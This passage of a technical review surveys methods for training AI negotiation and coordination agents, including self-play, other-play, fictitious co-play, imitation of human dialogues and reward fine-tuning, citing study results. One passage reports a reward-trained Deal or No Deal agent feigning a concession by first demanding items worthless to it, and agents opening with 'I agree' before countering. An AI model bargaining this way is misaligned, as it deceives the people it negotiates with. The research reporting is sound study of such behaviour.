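People can still reach deals with self-play agents, even selfish ones, which did so in more than 70% of games. One likely reason is that offers and acceptances have fixed meanings in the contract game, which removes many of the conventions that could differ between separate training runs. The agents' networks also chose only how many clauses to change, and a fixed rule then picked the changes that gained the agent the most. Sunder and colleagues included the rule partly because a network without it might learn to negotiate in ways that suit other programs but not people. In the Deal or No Deal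 game, the self-play agent that Li and colleagues tested also did reasonably well, earning 6.50 points and leaving people 5.86.

### Other-play

Some researchers argue that self-play fails because the agent trains with only one partner, and that enough variety among partners can replace human data. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced one version of this idea, for cases where the rules give no reason to prefer one convention over another.

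Suppose two strangers must each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, since that scores the most with a copy of itself. But an agent from another training run may have settled on any of the nine, so the two match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever.

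Other-play finds this solution by relabeling the game at random during training. Self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the average reward when the two players use policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play instead maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers and leaves the odd one in place, so an agent that chooses one of the nine has a partner who may choose any of them.

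Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players build five stacks of cards, one per color, in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. A player can use a token to point out all the partner's cards of one color or number. The third wrong play ends the game. In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the colors.

Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 23.97 when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32 and barely changed the score with themselves. When the agents also learned to predict whether their cards were playable, the score with agents from other runs rose to 22.07.

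Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same method, so its score with other programs was a poor predictor of its score with people.

Other-play requires the designer to specify which relabelings are allowed, and its proof assumes that the partner also trained with other-play. People haven't trained this way and may, for example, bring habits from earlier games with friends.

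### What people think of a learned teammate

A good score doesn't mean that people like the partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people each played three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, without knowing which was which.

Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it played better. Only the question about mental workload showed no clear preference. The 19 experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Three participants who had reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored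 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

Participants' comments help explain their dissatisfaction. After the agent ignored several hints, one complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Experienced players rely on recognizing familiar situations, which helps them less when an agent has unfamiliar habits. Hanabi has no offers to refuse, so dissatisfaction shows up only in the ratings, but a dissatisfied person in a negotiation could leave.

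In a later, larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people rated eight types of agent. The other-play agent again got low ratings, although it had the highest average score when paired with a wide range of other programs. People's ratings of an agent correlated only weakly with the score they achieved with it (0.35, or 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded).

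People objected to visible mistakes. Participants could press a button when a move seemed questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed a played card concerned a card already known to be unplayable. Agents trained by off-belief learning were among the highest rated. The first stage of this method teaches an agent to rely only on what the game reveals, without reading hidden meanings into a partner's moves. In later stages, the agent assumes that its partner plays like an agent from the stage before. An agent trained without human data can therefore earn good ratings, though the researchers had no access to human-imitating agents for comparison.

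### Fictitious co-play

Unlike other-play, which varies the labels, fictitious co-play varies the partners an agent trains with. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first trained 32 self-play agents from different random seeds. They saved each agent at the start of training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end. The saved agents differ in their conventions because of the seeds, and in skill because they were saved at different stages. The researchers then froze all 96 and trained a new agent to find a best response to the whole pool. Since the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

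In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds of Overcooked with different agents. In this game, two cooks share a kitchen and get the same reward for each soup they deliver. People delivered more soups with an agent trained by fictitious co-play than with a self-play agent, and they preferred it as a partner. One participant noticed that some partners moved out of the way while others got stuck.

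The agent did much better when its training partners included unskilled ones. When it was tested with a program that imitated people, the pair delivered 10.6 soups per round, compared with 4.7 if the agent had trained only with fully trained partners.

The new agent also beat one trained with a model of human play, but Strouse and colleagues built that model from very little data. They recorded five games in each of five kitchens and used half of the recordings for the training partner. The result shows that a varied pool can beat a small human sample, but not how it would compare with an archive as large as Diplomacy's.

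More recent tests also support training with varied partners, but show that varying the partners alone isn't enough. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a test with 40 people in which an agent trained with varied, deliberately imperfect partners coordinated better than agents trained by other methods. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained in varied kitchens as well as with varied partners. In a test with 73 people, it earned more than agents trained by fictitious co-play and several later methods, even though those agents had trained in the test kitchens and it had not. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The agents that had each trained in a single kitchen failed when paired with other programs in 100 unfamiliar kitchens.

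### Can varied partners replace people in bargaining?

Hanabi and Overcooked give both players the same reward, so neither gains by pushing for a convention that favors itself. In bargaining, how much an agent learns to demand depends on the partners in its training pool. Suppose a seller trains against buyers whose demands are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 of a $1,000 surplus. A demand of x dollars succeeds with probability 1 − x/1,000, so the expected gain is x(1 − x/1,000), which is highest at x = 500. If all the buyers demand less than $200, the seller does best by asking for about $800, which a person who expects half will refuse.

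Relabeling could help in the simplest cases. If the seller and the buyer are interchangeable and must use the same policy, their best policy is to demand $500 each. But Hu and colleagues' proof covers only games with a shared reward, and real negotiators are rarely interchangeable. In the ultimatum game the roles differ, so symmetry gives the proposer no reason to offer half.

Fictitious co-play also needs a known reward. Strouse and colleagues warn that it may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task. In the ultimatum game, a responder trained only for money eventually accepts $1. An untrained responder might accept half of all offers whatever their size, which gives the proposer no reason to offer more. A half-trained one may still reject $1 more often than $500, because it gains little by learning to accept $1. A pool with many half-trained responders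 could teach the proposer to be more generous, but the amount it offered would depend on how fast the responders learned and when the researchers saved them. The researchers would still need data on people to find out whether they would accept $200.

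## Why do policies learned from human negotiations not carry over to new ones?

Transcripts of real negotiations contain evidence of what people accept, but each collection covers one kind of negotiation, with its own goods, prices and rules. An agent that imitates the transcripts often does worse than people even in that setting, and it may have little evidence of what people accept in another.

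### Predicting the next move

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) hired online workers to bargain over goods from Craigslist classified ads. They collected 6,682 dialogues based on 1,402 ads for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Both workers saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. In one dialogue, the seller listed a ten-year-old television at $275, the buyer's target was $192, and they settled on $225 with delivery.

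The simplest imitation policy treats a dialogue as a string of words and learns to predict the next word. When He and colleagues found that such policies struggle to learn strategy and language at the same time, they divided the work among three components. A parser with hand-written rules reduces each message to a dialogue act, so that "How about 150?" becomes propose(150). A neural network, called the manager, predicts the next act from the earlier ones. A generator then looks up a recorded sentence that served the same purpose in a similar context and inserts the new price.

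Training adjusts the manager to maximize the sum, over all recorded turns, of

log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, c).

Here zₜ is the act at turn t and c describes the item and the agent's role. If sellers in the recordings countered a certain offer 80% of the time and accepted it 20% of the time, the best-fitting probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

He and colleagues tested their agents with online workers. In the table, a score of 1 means the negotiator got their target price (the listing price, for a seller), and 0 means the agreed price was midway between the buyer's and seller's targets. Workers rated how human-like the agents were on a scale from 1 to 5.

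| Negotiator | Deals | Score per deal | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 91% | −0.07 | 4.3 |
| Imitation, word by word | 75% | −0.32 | 3.0 |
| Imitation of acts | 84% | 0.06 | 3.3 |
| Imitation of acts, prices set by a rule | 75% | 0.23 | 3.6 |

For the seller of the television, a score of −0.32 would mean a price of about $220, when the midpoint was $233.50. The word-by-word policy gave in quickly because phrases such as "deal" and "I can do that" are common in the recordings. As the buyer of a $60 fitness tracker, it offered $52 and then agreed to $60 when the seller repeated that price. The agent in the last row learned from people which act to choose, but used a hand-written rule to place its counteroffers halfway between the two sides' latest prices. It earned the most per deal and seemed the most human-like of the three, though it closed fewer deals than the agent that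 also imitated people's prices.

### Learning from recorded outcomes

Offline reinforcement learning uses the same recordings but takes their outcomes into account. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, trained a seller in this way on the Craigslist dialogues, because learning by trial and error with real people would take too long and cost too much. Their method learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that the agent will eventually receive if it makes move a in situation s. Training pushes this estimate toward

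r + γ max Q(s′, aᵢ),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ discounts later rewards and the maximum runs over the possible next moves aᵢ. A good final price thus raises the estimates for the moves that led to it.

The recordings don't show what follows a move that nobody made, so Q may be far too high for such a move, and choosing the move with the highest Q then favors these errors. CHAI limits the damage by considering only moves that resemble the recordings. GPT-2, a language model that Verma and colleagues fine-tuned on the dialogues, generates five replies. CHAI combines them with five candidate prices, scores all 25 combinations with Q, and picks one at random, favoring higher scores.

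A policy can fail with new partners even when the goods stay the same. In simulated talks with five different buyer programs, the best version of CHAI made a sale 89% of the time and earned 67% of the listing price on average, counting failures as zero. GPT-2 with the same dialogue training but without Q sold 33% of the time and earned 21%. One agent that He and colleagues trained to maximize its own score sold every time to two of the buyers but at most 11% of the time to the other three.

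Sixteen people also negotiated with a simpler version of CHAI and rated its human-likeness at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the language model alone. When a buyer offered $3,000 for an apartment listed at $3,395, the language model's counteroffer was $2,200 and CHAI's was $3,300. All these tests used Craigslist bargaining. Verma and colleagues warn that CHAI's design, which has a separate component for prices, may not transfer directly to other domains, although choosing moves by their estimated value should work for any task with a goal.

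### What ties a policy to its source

The price component shows how much such an agent depends on its setting. CHAI draws candidate prices between 70% and 100% of the last price offered, which roughly matches what sellers did in the recordings. Suppose it sells the Honda from the business-school exercise, for which a dealer will pay $12,500, and the last price offered is $14,750. Its candidates then range from $10,325 to $14,750, and about half are below what the dealer would pay.

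Its reward also fits Craigslist better than the Honda. A sale earns ten points multiplied by the sale price divided by the listing price, and a rejection loses 20 points. If the car is listed at $14,750 and a buyer offers $13,000, holding out for $13,400 is worthwhile under this reward only if the chance of success is at least 99%. A seller who can still go to the dealer needs only a 56% chance.

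The language components have similar limits. The parser built by He and colleagues detects prices and phrases such as "go lower", and they had to write different rules for the items in Deal or No Deal. Their generator reuses recorded sentences about goods for sale, which would help little in a negotiation over salary and holidays. A modern language model could supply the wording, but the manager could still handle only acts with a single price.

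Private values are another problem, because the recordings show what people did but not what they would have accepted. The Craigslist sellers had no reservation prices, so He and colleagues assumed 70% of the listing price. For the television this is $192.50, which puts the seller's gain at $32.50. They also assumed that the buyer's reservation price was the listing price, which puts the buyer's gain at $50. But if the seller would have taken $150, the seller gained $75, more than the buyer. An agent that uses these estimates to learn which deals are fair will therefore learn different prices depending on the assumption.

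The agent also has to guess what its partner wants. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) studied this in CaSiNo, a game in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. Each camper has one of six possible orders of priority, which is kept private. They then applied their method to Deal or No Deal and measured the squared error of the predicted probabilities. A perfect prediction scores 0, and giving all six orders the same probability scores 0.167.

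A language model that predicted the probabilities directly scored about 0.32, worse than a uniform guess. In Cui and Lin's method, a language model rates how well the conversation fits each order, and Bayes' rule is then used to update the probabilities. This procedure carried over to the new game, scoring 0.144 without any examples from it, and a few examples improved the score to 0.117.

A model trained by imitation can also learn actions without the reasons behind them. Cui and Lin trained a smaller model to reproduce both the beliefs and the actions of their Bayesian system. When they replaced the smaller model's stated belief with a badly wrong one, its action changed in only 1.8% of turns. Such a model may keep making its usual offers to a partner who wants something else.

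Refusals are rare in the recordings. In He and colleagues' test, pairs of people reached a deal 91% of the time. At that rate, about 600 of the 6,682 recorded dialogues would have ended without a deal. With roughly nine turns per dialogue, the decision to walk away would make up about 1% of the training examples. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* that paid online workers have a reason to choose short, easy negotiations, and that anonymity and the lack of repeated contact also distort how they bargain.

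He and colleagues used an imitation policy as a practice partner for a negotiation agent. The policy often gave in after the other side had insisted on a price for a few turns, whereas real people became annoyed. An agent that practised against it to maximize its own score learned never to concede, and only 22% of its negotiations with people ended in a deal.

More data from the new setting would help, but thousands of paid negotiations are expensive. Kwon and colleagues suggest asking people only how they would respond to moves that are new to the practice partner. They estimate that each answer takes less than a minute, so 50 people could provide 500 answers in about ten minutes. Their experiments, however, used a program trained on the full Deal or No Deal data instead of people.

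### From Craigslist to the used car

Shea and Yu tested two agents trained on Craigslist data as sellers in the Honda exercise. Each agent held 100 simulated negotiations with a GPT-4 buyer. The fairness score is the difference between the two sides' gains, written as a negative fraction of the $1,000 surplus:

fairness = −|seller's gain − buyer's gain| / 1,000.

A price of $13,000 scores 0, $13,250 scores −0.5, and both $12,500 and $13,500 score −1.

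| Seller | Average price | Average fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, Craigslist data | $12,978 | −0.59 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, Craigslist data | $13,224 | −0.68 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | $12,644 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4, prompted | $12,968 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4, prompted with feedback from practice | $13,242 | −0.54 |

The imitation agent's average price was almost an even split because prices that were too high and too low canceled out, but its typical deal was about $295 away from an even split. The offline agent had a lower fairness score but earned its owner $246 more per sale.

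Shea and Yu attribute the low scores partly to a mismatch in reservation prices, which are stated in the exercise but must be inferred from the Craigslist data. They see this as an inherent weakness of learning from data, since an agent needs new recordings to perform well in each new domain. But GPT-4, which had no Craigslist training, did about as well as the imitation agent, and GPT-3.5 did worse than both trained agents. Low scores in this exercise are therefore not specific to agents trained on human negotiations. The fairness-driven agent that Shea and Yu designed for the exercise scored −0.12.

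The two agents were also rebuilt versions of the originals. The imitation agent set its prices with the split-the-difference rule, so it had learned from people only which act to choose. The offline agent's objective was fair outcomes, whereas CHAI's was revenue. GPT-3.5 worded the imitation agent's messages, which removed one obstacle to transfer. The comparison also lacks an agent trained on recordings of the car exercise itself, which would show how much the change of setting reduced performance. The result is consistent with poor transfer but doesn't establish it.

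### Transfer without human transcripts

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They trained a small language model separately on six tasks, mainly by rewarding good outcomes, and then tested each version on all six. The table shows scores for four of the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Marketplace, another price negotiation, the agent is the buyer. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter negotiate five issues, including salary and holidays. In Calendar, the agent arranges a meeting time.

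| Training task | Craigslist | Marketplace | Deal or No Deal | Job Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Craigslist | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Marketplace | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Job Interview | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Calendar | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

Training on one price negotiation helped considerably with the other. Training on Deal or No Deal did not help with either, and training on Calendar cut the Craigslist score by almost half. These agents learned mainly from reward, so dependence on the training domain is not limited to policies learned from human transcripts. Transcripts have the further problem of gaps in private values and refusals. Demonstrations can still be necessary, because reward alone did not improve the model on Craigslist. The model rarely tried a low opening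 offer until Hua and colleagues had trained it on demonstrations.

Transfer seems easier when the type of negotiation stays the same. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller trained by reward to maximize its surplus also did well with new buyer behaviors and price ranges. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer reached a deal in 75% of negotiations with a stronger seller model that was not used in its training, compared with 60.5% before training. The partners in these tests were programs, so the results don't show whether people would accept the offers.

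### Why the copy is weaker than the original

Chess offers the clearest evidence on how well imitation reproduces skill, because it has millions of recorded games and a precise measure of strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine programs that predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games by players in a different rating range, from 1100 to 1900. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the strongest version predicts 53% of the moves of the players it imitates but plays hundreds of rating points below them. With a 200-point gap, the stronger player scores about 76% on average.

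The weakest versions, in contrast, seem to outplay the people they imitate. Suppose ten weak players face the same ten positions, and each makes a mistake in a different one. The most common move in every position is still the right one, so a program that always picks it avoids all ten mistakes. Stronger players are better because they calculate ahead, which a network that chooses a move without searching can't reproduce. The strongest version comes closest to its players in very fast games, where people have little time to calculate. Jacob and colleagues report a similar shortfall in Go, where programs trained on masters' games reached only a middling expert level.

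A policy that imitates recorded negotiations may also be weaker because people bargain more aggressively than the recordings suggest. Kwon and colleagues reached this conclusion after having 101 people play Deal or No Deal against several agents. Even the agent trained on the full set of human dialogues scored fewer points on average than its human partners.

Imitation also gives no protection against a partner who looks for weaknesses. Suppose one recorded seller in five accepted $12,700 for the Honda, while the other four never would have. A policy that ignores earlier refusals will have a 20% chance of accepting this offer each time, so a buyer who makes it up to five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of getting the car. A policy that considers the whole conversation could learn to keep refusing, but only if the recordings contain enough buyers who repeat their offers.

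Accurate imitation also doesn't guarantee a deal, as Shea and Yu point out. Training reduces the average prediction error and gives every turn equal weight, although some turns matter far more than others. For example, a policy that matches a human car seller in nine turns but rejects a good final offer in the tenth is 90% accurate and makes no sale.

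## Is it enough to start from human data and then train for reward?

An imitation policy reproduces the way people talk and the offers they usually make, but it bargains poorly. An obvious remedy is to start from such a policy and then train it to earn more. The common recipe has three steps:

1. Train an imitation policy on recorded negotiations.
2. Make two copies of it. One becomes the agent, and the other stands in for a person.
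3. Let the copies negotiate thousands of times, and make the agent's actions more probable when they lead to high scores.

The designer has to decide whether the second copy also learns. If it does, the two copies can drift away from human behavior together, as in ordinary self-play. If it stays fixed, the agent learns a best response to an imitation policy, which differs from people in ways the agent can exploit.

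### Training for reward in Deal or No Deal

Lewis and colleagues paid online workers 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a perfect score. The workers reached a deal in 80.1% of dialogues. The researchers then trained a network on each dialogue twice, once from each side. The network takes one player's item values as input and predicts the conversation word by word, including the other player's words. Another part of the network predicts the final division of the items.

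The resulting agent compromised too readily. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so an acceptance is often the most probable single reply. For example, a policy might give "deal" a probability of 40% and six different counteroffers 10% each. Their agents favored probable words by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. If we treat each reply as one word, this raises the probability of "deal" to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%.

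For the third step, the agent held 4,086 practice negotiations. After each one, every word that the agent had produced received the credit

γᵀ⁻ᵗ (r − μ),

where r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the word's position in it. The discount γ was 0.95, so later words counted for more. If the average is 6 and the agent scores 8, the last word gets a credit of 2 and a word ten places earlier gets 1.2. Positive credit makes a word more probable in that situation, and negative credit makes it less probable. A failed negotiation gives the last word a credit of −6, which is a strong lesson, but the agent receives it only if the practice partner lets negotiations fail.

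When both copies learned, their language drifted away from human English because the score depends only on how the players divide the items and doesn't reward human-like wording. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze the partner and, after every four reward updates, trained the agent once on the human dialogues. They checked the result with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point in a human message. Perplexity was 5.47 for the imitation policy and 5.86 for the reward-trained agent, so the agent's language had changed only slightly.

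With planning added, the agent generates ten candidate messages before each turn, simulates five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sends the candidate with the highest average score. The simulated replies come from the agent's own network, so they have the same faults as the practice partner. In the table, failed negotiations count as zero.

| Agent | Score with imitation policy | Deals with imitation policy | Score with people | People's score | Deals with people |
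|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward-trained | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward-trained with planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

All three reward-seeking agents closed more deals than the imitation agent when negotiating with the imitation policy, but fewer when negotiating with people. Over all negotiations with people, the imitation agent averaged 4.7 points. Reward training lowered that average to 4.3, while planning without reward training raised it to 5.2. Lewis and colleagues say that reward training improved results with people, but this is true only of the negotiations that ended in a deal, where the reward-trained agent averaged 6.4 points and the imitation agent 6.2.

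Some of the agents' habits explain the difference. The agents often repeated the same demand in new words, which worked better on the practice partner than on people. The agent with both reward training and planning also opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end of a conversation, so the agent's network predicted that they would lead to acceptance.

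Other tactics worked on people too. In one game, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books as if this were a concession. It scored 10 points and the person scored 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and messages in the human data were usually honest.

Participants believed they were negotiating with other people, and few seemed to realize they weren't. Their refusals were therefore probably a reaction to how the agents bargained, not to the agents being machines.

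### A partner that rarely walks away

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that the method itself is at fault. Since about 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, a partner trained on them tends to agree however bad the offer is. In one practice game, the partner valued the hat at 7 points, each of three balls at 1 and the books at 0. The agent asked for the hat and the balls, and the partner replied "deal", which left it with two books and 0 points.

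An agent that trains with such a partner learns not to concede, as He and colleagues' agent did. If the partner accepts nine offers in ten whatever their terms, demanding $800 of a $1,000 surplus earns $720 on average, while demanding $500 earns $450. With people, judging by the ultimatum game, demanding $800 would earn less than $400 on average. When Chawla and colleagues paired two copies of the reward-trained agent, both kept restating their demands until they ran out of turns.

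The researchers tried two remedies. The first changes the agent's reward, using the full version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If the agent scores x and its partner scores y, the reward is

x − a · max(0, y − x) − b · max(0, x − y).

The selfish agents had a = b = 0, so only their own points counted. The fair agents had a = b = 0.75, so they lost three quarters of a point for each point of difference, whether they were ahead or behind. For a fair agent, an 8–4 deal in its favor is worth 5 and a 6–6 deal is worth 6.

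The second remedy changes the practice partner. Chawla and colleagues trained one selfish and one fair agent against the imitation policy, then froze these two and used them as partners for four new agents. A negotiation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both sides got zero points. An agent that never conceded would often score zero against a stubborn partner.

This gave six agents. About 100 people negotiated with each one, and no one took part more than once. Failures again count as zero in the scores.

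| Agent's reward | Practice partner | No deal | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation policy | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 |
| Fair | Imitation policy | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 5.80 | 5.59 |

Among the selfish agents, training with a selfish partner cut the failure rate from about one in five to one in ten, a statistically significant difference. The agent also found deals that suited both sides. In one game, a person valued the only book at 10 points and everything else at zero. The agent first asked for the book, then proposed to take the ball and two hats instead, which gave it 7 points and the person all 10. The contract agents of Sunder and colleagues also closed somewhat more deals when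 trained against selfish partners.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the selfish agent that practiced with the selfish partner performed best. The evidence that it was best for its owner is weaker, because the six agents' own scores did not differ significantly. It mainly benefited the people on the other side, who earned 6.18 points with this agent and 4.70 with the standard one. An owner who wants more deals could also have used the fair reward, which kept failures at 5–6% with every practice partner. People were more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them more, although the selfish agent with the selfish partner came close.

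The failure rates also depend on a correction. In nearly 30% of the negotiations, the division the person entered didn't match the agent's. Under the original rules both sides would have scored zero, though the researchers usually worked out which deal the two had meant and counted it. This makes the rates a better measure of whether people accepted the offers, but they aren't comparable with those of Lewis and colleagues. In real use, an agent that records the wrong deal would also cause a dispute.

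A stubborn partner is still a poor model of a person. It never quits over an insulting offer, and the negotiation fails only when the messages run out. An agent can learn from it that deadlock lowers its reward, but not that a person might walk out after a second low offer. Chawla and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, so that the agent learns when to press and when to concede. They tried to train such an agent, but learning became unstable when the partner didn't stay fixed.

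### Asking an expert about unfamiliar moves

Kwon and colleagues kept the imitation partner but tried to correct it during training. Their agents play Deal or No Deal using five dialogue acts (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) instead of sentences. To test the effect of poor data, they built a restricted training set from dialogues in which fewer than half of the acts were unique. These dialogues were shorter and contained more agreement than those in the full collection.

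An agent that imitated this set was passive. It often accepted quickly, and its partners outscored it. An agent trained for reward against the passive policy became aggressive and kept repeating the same unfair proposal. In simulation it had the largest lead over its partners, but the fewest deals and the lowest share of Pareto-optimal ones. A mixed agent, which alternated between reward and imitation as in Lewis and colleagues' work, stayed close to the passive behavior in the data.

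Kwon and colleagues trace the aggression to the frozen partner. As the agent explores, it makes moves that are rare or absent in the human data, and the partner has never learned how to answer them. Its replies may therefore reward bad behavior. Their method, called targeted data acquisition, finds these moves and collects better replies:

1. The agent negotiates with the partner many times.
2. The program scores each negotiation by the agent's most surprising act.
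3. In the 500 most surprising negotiations, an expert takes over the partner's role and finishes the conversation.
4. The program adds these conversations to the data, retrains the partner and continues to train the agent against it.

The score of a negotiation is

s = min log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, c),

where p is the probability that the partner's network gives to the agent's act xₜ after the earlier acts, c describes the items and their values, and the minimum runs over the agent's acts. If the three acts in a negotiation have probabilities of 0.4, 0.02 and 0.3, the score is log 0.02, or −3.9. A negotiation whose least likely act has a probability of 0.2 scores −1.6, so the expert would see the first one sooner. Once the partner has learned to disagree or leave when the agent badgers it, badgering no longer pays.

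In simulation, the new agent kept a larger lead over its partner than the mixed agent did, and more of its deals were Pareto optimal than the purely reward-trained agent's. But only 4% of its negotiations reached the highest possible joint score, slightly more than the reward-trained agent's 3% and less than the mixed agent's 6% and the imitation policy's 7%.

Negotiations with 101 people produced the same ordering, although on average the people outscored every agent. In one game with two books, three hats and a ball, the agents valued each book at 2, the ball at 6 and the hats at nothing. The person valued each book and each hat at 2.

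| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | 10 | 4 |
| Mixed | 0 | 10 |
| Targeted data acquisition | 8 | 6 |

The mixed agent accepted when the person asked for everything. The agent with targeted data reached the most balanced deal, but it kept a hat that was worthless to it and would have raised the person's score to 8.

Participants rated the new agent and the mixed agent as the fairest and most effective, and said they would like the new agent to represent them. But they also rated the new agent as the biggest pushover, so a high rating for effectiveness is weak evidence that an agent protects its owner's interests.

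Since the expert was an imitation policy and not a person, the results show only that a better imitation policy can correct a worse one. Choosing the most surprising negotiations helped only when the starting data were poor. With more varied data, choosing at random worked better.

### Self-play from a human starting point

In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) tried the other option and let all the copies learn. They started the self-play method behind DORA from networks trained on human games instead of random ones. They call the method deep Nash value iteration (DNVI) because it learns the value of each position from an approximate Nash equilibrium computed there.

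They also trained a version called DNVI-NPU, for "no proposal update". The network that suggests candidate orders first learns from human games and is then frozen, while the value network keeps learning during the agent's training games. The table shows how one agent of each kind scored against six copies of an agent built from human data. An agent exactly as skilled as the other six would average 14.3%.

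| Single agent | Training updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| DNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

Both versions scored higher against SearchBots than DORA did, which used no human data and scored 11.0%. Their newer network design doesn't explain the result, because a SearchBot retrained with it scored only 13.9% against the original SearchBots. Freezing the proposals helped most. DNVI-NPU, the version with frozen proposals, scored 36.3% after the shortest training.

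Further self-play then made DNVI-NPU perform worse among human-like agents. It seems to have moved the agent away from the conventions of the players it would meet. DNVI also declined, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The freeze works because the training program considers only orders that the proposal network suggests. In DNVI, as in DORA, this network learns from each equilibrium, and its new suggestions become the candidates for the next one. Suppose people choose a certain order 20% of the time, and each round of training halves its probability. After eight rounds the probability is below 0.1%, and the order will probably no longer be among the candidates. The agent then stops learning how to respond when someone plays it.

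With frozen proposals, the candidate orders still come from the imitation policy. The equilibrium can favor some of them over others, so the simulated players gradually diverge from people. But they still choose among orders that people would plausibly give, and the value network learns from the resulting positions.

DNVI-NPU also trains a second proposal network, which it uses only in real games. When Bakhtin and colleagues replaced this network with the human one, the agent's score among SearchBots after 50,000 updates fell from 36.3% to 25.7%. The learned proposals therefore made the agent stronger, even though using them during training led it away from human conventions.

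The drift also shows in predictions of human moves. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) took agents from different stages of training and tested them on about 630 human games that were not used to train the imitation policy. DNVI started as a copy of the imitation policy but, like DORA, diverged from human play as training went on.

The researchers also placed retrained versions of the agents in games with a mixed population of eight programs built on human games. DNVI averaged 15% and DORA 13%, both close to an equal share, while DNVI-NPU averaged 20%. Most of the benefit of starting from human data was therefore gone by the end of training unless the proposals stayed frozen. Agents trained with a lasting penalty for departing from human play did better than all three.

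### Best response to an imitation policy

If drift comes from letting the other players learn, a designer could have them all follow a fixed imitation policy. Bakhtin and colleagues trained BRBot this way, in games where one player sought only reward and the other six followed the imitation policy. BRBot is an approximate best response to that policy, as the reward-trained agents in Deal or No Deal were to their own imitation policy.

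An agent's owner wants a best response to real people. But an imitation policy is only an estimate of how people behave, and a reward-seeking agent looks for the actions that earn the most reward under that estimate. Some of these actions score well only because the estimate is wrong.

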